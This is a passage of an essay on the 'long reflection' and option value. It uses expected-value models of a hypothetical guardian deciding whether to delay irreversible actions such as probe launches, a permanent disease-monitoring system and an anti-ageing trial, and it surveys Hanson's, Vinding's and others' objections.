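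*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that people in a future containing suffering on a vast scale would probably lack the power or the will to stop it, since otherwise it wouldn't have become so bad. The essay quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes on how to prevent such outcomes, as saying that the main worry is things going wrong by accident and passing a point of no return, not careful, altruistic thinkers being in charge. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni's warning that if people settle distant stars before they have reflected together, the distances could make later cooperation very difficult.

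Gloor still sees some option value, because some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, and later people could reduce it. They might also discover something that changes which risks seem most important. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the option is worth more to someone who trusts future people to be altruistic but is unsure which moral view is right, and little to someone who mainly doubts whether future people will be altruistic at all.

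A guardian could work only in a world with enough cooperation to support one. Its successors are therefore more likely than average to use what they learn, which strengthens its case for waiting. But the worlds that most need a guardian are the least likely to have one, so a guardian can't replace efforts to prevent the worst outcomes beforehand.

Even a cooperative world might choose badly. One commenter on the essay points out that people could reflect at length and still endorse cruel punishment or accept an enormous risk of suffering for an enormous benefit. Another warns that option value comes with "option disvalue", because keeping options open also leaves open the possibility of losing control.

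That danger grows with the length of the reflection. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) observe in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* that a group which repeatedly has the chance to take a hard-to-reverse step will almost certainly take it eventually, unless the yearly probability keeps falling towards zero. They had in mind social movements, which can easily grow large or become political but can't easily go back. By the same arithmetic, a guardian with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of wrongly permitting a permanent catastrophe has about an 86 percent chance of doing so within 10,000 years.

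### The effect of patience

Under the earlier rule, people should act now only if *p* is below *b*/(*qL*). That limit was 10 percent with a gain of 2 from acting early, a 20 percent chance that the action proves bad and a lasting loss of 100. At a discount rate of 1 percent, a loss of 100 equals losing 1 a year forever. A more patient guardian would count the same yearly loss as a larger total, and so would set a lower limit.

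The table shows the limit on *p* with no other risks, and then with each of two complications added separately.

| Discount rate | No other risks | A 0.1 percent yearly chance that civilisation ends | A 2 percent chance that a ban is never lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40% | 41% | 48% |
| 1% | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 8.1% |

If there are no other risks, the limit approaches zero as the guardian becomes more patient. A guardian that didn't discount at all would block every action with any chance of being both bad and permanent.

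A yearly chance that civilisation ends whatever the guardian does prevents this, because it acts as a higher discount rate, like the hazards described earlier. *Extinction risk and longtermism* describes this adjustment as standard in economics. With a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the limit never falls below 1 percent. But a long reflection is supposed to begin only after people have reduced this risk to almost nothing, so the risk would no longer limit the guardian's caution.

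The last column, which doesn't depend on danger, assumes that a good action would bring 1 a year forever and that there is a 2 percent chance the guardian's ban will outlast the reason for it. A more patient guardian should care more about losing those benefits permanently. This loss grows in proportion to the possible damage, so the limit never falls below 8 percent. A patient guardian that blocks everything is counting the permanent losses from acting but not those from refusing.

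The protected period might also collapse before people learned anything, leaving others free to take the blocked action. If the chance of collapse were one half, a ban would prevent only half the expected loss. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the original limit would then double from 10 to 20 percent.

The same comparison matters for how long the reflection should last. If the future will last a billion years and every year is worth the same, a 10,000-year delay loses only 0.001 percent of its value, which supports MacAskill's view that such a delay is very short. But if the reflection added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year, the expected loss from that risk would be about 1 percent, a thousand times as much. So a patient guardian should worry much less about lost time than about what could go wrong during the delay.

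### Three requests

To decide a particular request, the guardian needs two more quantities. Let *s* be the chance that a delay would expose a bad action and lead people to stop it. Let *k* be the chance that the delay would permanently prevent the action, and *G* the lasting benefit people can expect from it. Delay is then better than going ahead if

*spqL* > *b* + *kG*.

If people would learn nothing, or would ignore what they learned, *s* is zero and delay has no value of this kind. Another reason to wait is that the action itself may become more beneficial later (MichaelA, 2023, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*).

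**Probes to another galaxy.** A group wants to launch self-replicating probes, and the guardian is considering a fifty-year delay. If the probes are good, they would bring a lasting benefit of 1,000. There is a 20 percent chance they are bad, and in that case a 50 percent chance that nobody could stop them, which would cause a lasting loss of 1,000. The delay would lose 1 unit of value. Launching now has an expected value of about 800 − 100 = 700, so an ordinary calculation favours it.

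If the probes are bad, fifty years of research has a 40 percent chance of showing this, and there is a 75 percent chance that people would act on the finding. That makes *s* 30 percent, so the delay would prevent a loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. There is also a 2 percent chance that the delay would become a permanent ban, which adds an expected loss of 0.02 × 800 = 16. The delay itself adds a loss of 1, for a total of 17. Because 30 is greater than 17, the guardian should delay the launch and set a date for review.

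Suppose research goes on at the same rate and finds nothing wrong. The probes then become less likely to be bad, and another delay becomes less useful:

| Date | Chance that the probes are bad | Saved by another fifty years | Cost of another fifty years | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 30.0 | 17.0 | Delay |
| After one review with no bad news | 13% | 19.6 | 18.4 | Delay |
| After two | 8% | 12.4 | 19.3 | Allow |

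If the chance of a permanent ban rose from 2 percent to more than about 3.6 percent, the first decision would change and the guardian should allow the launch at once. The case for delay therefore depends partly on a reliable review date. The guardian should refuse outright if the launch had a negative expected value and no research was likely to change that. With these benefits and losses, the expected value is negative when the chance that the probes are bad exceeds two-thirds.

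**A permanent defence against engineered diseases.** Engineers propose an automated system that would monitor every laboratory in the world. To stop anyone from disabling it, they would make it impossible to switch off. Without the system, there is a 0.3 percent chance each year of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. The system itself has a 15 percent chance of proving oppressive, which would cause a lasting loss of 400, so the expected loss is 60.

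A ten-year delay has a 40 percent chance of exposing this fault and leading people to correct it, which gives an expected gain of 24. But the chance of a catastrophe during those ten years is about 3 percent, which gives an expected loss of 29.6. If the only choices were to install the permanent system now or wait without it, the guardian should allow the installation now, even though nobody could ever remove the system.

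A temporary version would be better. Suppose the engineers can build one that expires after ten years and gives 80 percent of the protection. It adds 5.9 in risk compared with the permanent system but still saves 24. The guardian should therefore allow the temporary version and decide about permanence when it expires. It should permit the permanent system at once only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above about 1.3 percent, because the temporary version's weaker protection would then add more than 24 in risk.

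The temporary version must really expire. If officials always renewed it without looking at the evidence, the chance of correcting a fault would fall towards zero, and the guardian would lose its reason for choosing the temporary version.

**A trial of a treatment that stops ageing.** A commenter on the forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* doubts that people would fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for thousands of years, anything that extended life beyond 120. Suppose researchers ask to give 10,000 volunteers a treatment that stops ageing, and there is a 70 percent chance that it would be good for society, bringing 1 unit of benefit a year. If it is good, the trial has a 60 percent chance of showing this and letting everyone use the treatment twenty years earlier. The expected benefit of the trial is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 20 = 8.4.

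The trial costs 1 to run. If the treatment proves bad for society, there is a 2 percent chance that nobody could stop it from spreading beyond the trial, perhaps because too many people demand it. The lasting loss would be 500, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.02 × 500 = 3. Adding the cost of the trial gives 4, which is less than the benefit. The guardian should allow the trial and, if the results are good, let use expand in stages under a cap.

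The guardian should refuse the trial if the chance of losing control is above about 4.9 percent, or if the trial has less than about a 29 percent chance of showing that a good treatment is good. The second chance could be that low if the worst effects would take a century to appear, for example because older generations never gave up power. The trial would then end long before anyone could judge the treatment.

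### The long reflection's defenders and critics

The guardian itself resembles the disease-monitoring system. It would be a protective measure, and people might never be able to remove it. The economist Robin Hanson's case against the idea, in Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rests largely on this. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes the main steps:

1. Many small choices, made by different people for similar reasons, add up within decades to changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost.
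2. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that prevented only nuclear war or pandemics.
3. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal.
4. If ending the regime required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

To put numbers on the last step, suppose the reflection can end only if ten blocs of countries all agree, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of agreeing. Any one vote then has only about a 35 percent chance of ending it. Repeated votes would help unless opposition hardened in the meantime, which is Hanson's third step.

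One commenter replied that a long reflection could permit very many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, as long as people could reverse them in principle and kept searching for the truth. Another answered that perhaps nothing except total extinction is irreversible if reversal can take any amount of effort. Both have a point, since the guardian could block little if "irreversible" meant impossible to reverse, but would have power over ordinary life if the word also covered changes that are merely hard to reverse.

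Schubert and Garfinkel avoid the choice by treating reversibility as a matter of degree, measured by the direct cost of going back. This fits the economics better, but Hanson's worry about the combined effect of small changes remains.

Defenders of the long reflection can reply that the alternative also puts permanent power in a few hands. Schubert and Garfinkel describe the unilateralist's curse, in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. If fifty organisations could each launch probes, and each had an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a launch is safe, there would be about a 64 percent chance that at least one would launch. Asking them all to be careful may not be enough, which is a reason for some shared authority over such actions.

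The defenders' strongest argument is the one MacAskill drew from Aristotle's defence of slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* applies it to space, arguing that if people had settled other stars a few centuries ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and that people today might spread factory farming. Ord and MacAskill need only think that reflection is likely enough to catch a mistake of that size before it becomes permanent, and that the losses from reflecting are acceptable.

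MacAskill also hopes that people with very different values could support the same plan, because better knowledge and more cooperation are useful on almost any moral view. The essay adds that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. Its author thinks that stopping progress for a thousand years would be unworkable, but that AI systems might do more reflection in a few years than humans could in a thousand. That would make waiting much less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.05 percent a year, the total risk is about 0.5 percent over ten years and about 39 percent over a thousand. But faster thinking would help less if people had to live with a new arrangement before judging it, or needed time to accept conclusions AI systems had reached for them.

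The critics' objections are partly about timing. In the discussion of Hanson's article, one commenter notes that the reflection Ord imagined would take centuries, while people may have to deal with advanced AI within a century or two. The reflection might begin only after the most important choices had been made. Most remaining risks could also be local, in which case people who stayed on one planet to think would be less safe than people who had spread out. Stocker also doubts that humanity could remove the main risks before making any consequential decisions, or could keep a reflection going for 10,000 years without harming people or the environment.

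Some of the disagreement is about values. Several commenters would accept even an endless reflection if the alternative was extinction or a future shaped only by competition. Hanson has described a future in which copies of human minds run on computers and compete for work. In a reply that appears to be his own, he says it would contain much that he values, probably more than the present world does. He prefers this future without constraints to an eternal reflection, and isn't confident that the constraints people chose after a shorter reflection would improve it. In the terms used above, he gives *s* a low value and thinks much less is at stake in going ahead. More precise estimates of *p* wouldn't settle his dispute with Ord and MacAskill.

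The philosopher Magnus Vinding questions whether anyone could bring about a long reflection. He argues that civilisation tends to follow its immediate interests, so the belief that we can choose such a period may be an illusion. Even if people managed it, they might never agree, or malevolent people might take over the process. He concludes that nothing can replace reflecting now. Planning to leave the hard moral questions to a later age could become an excuse for neglecting them while people can still act on the answers.
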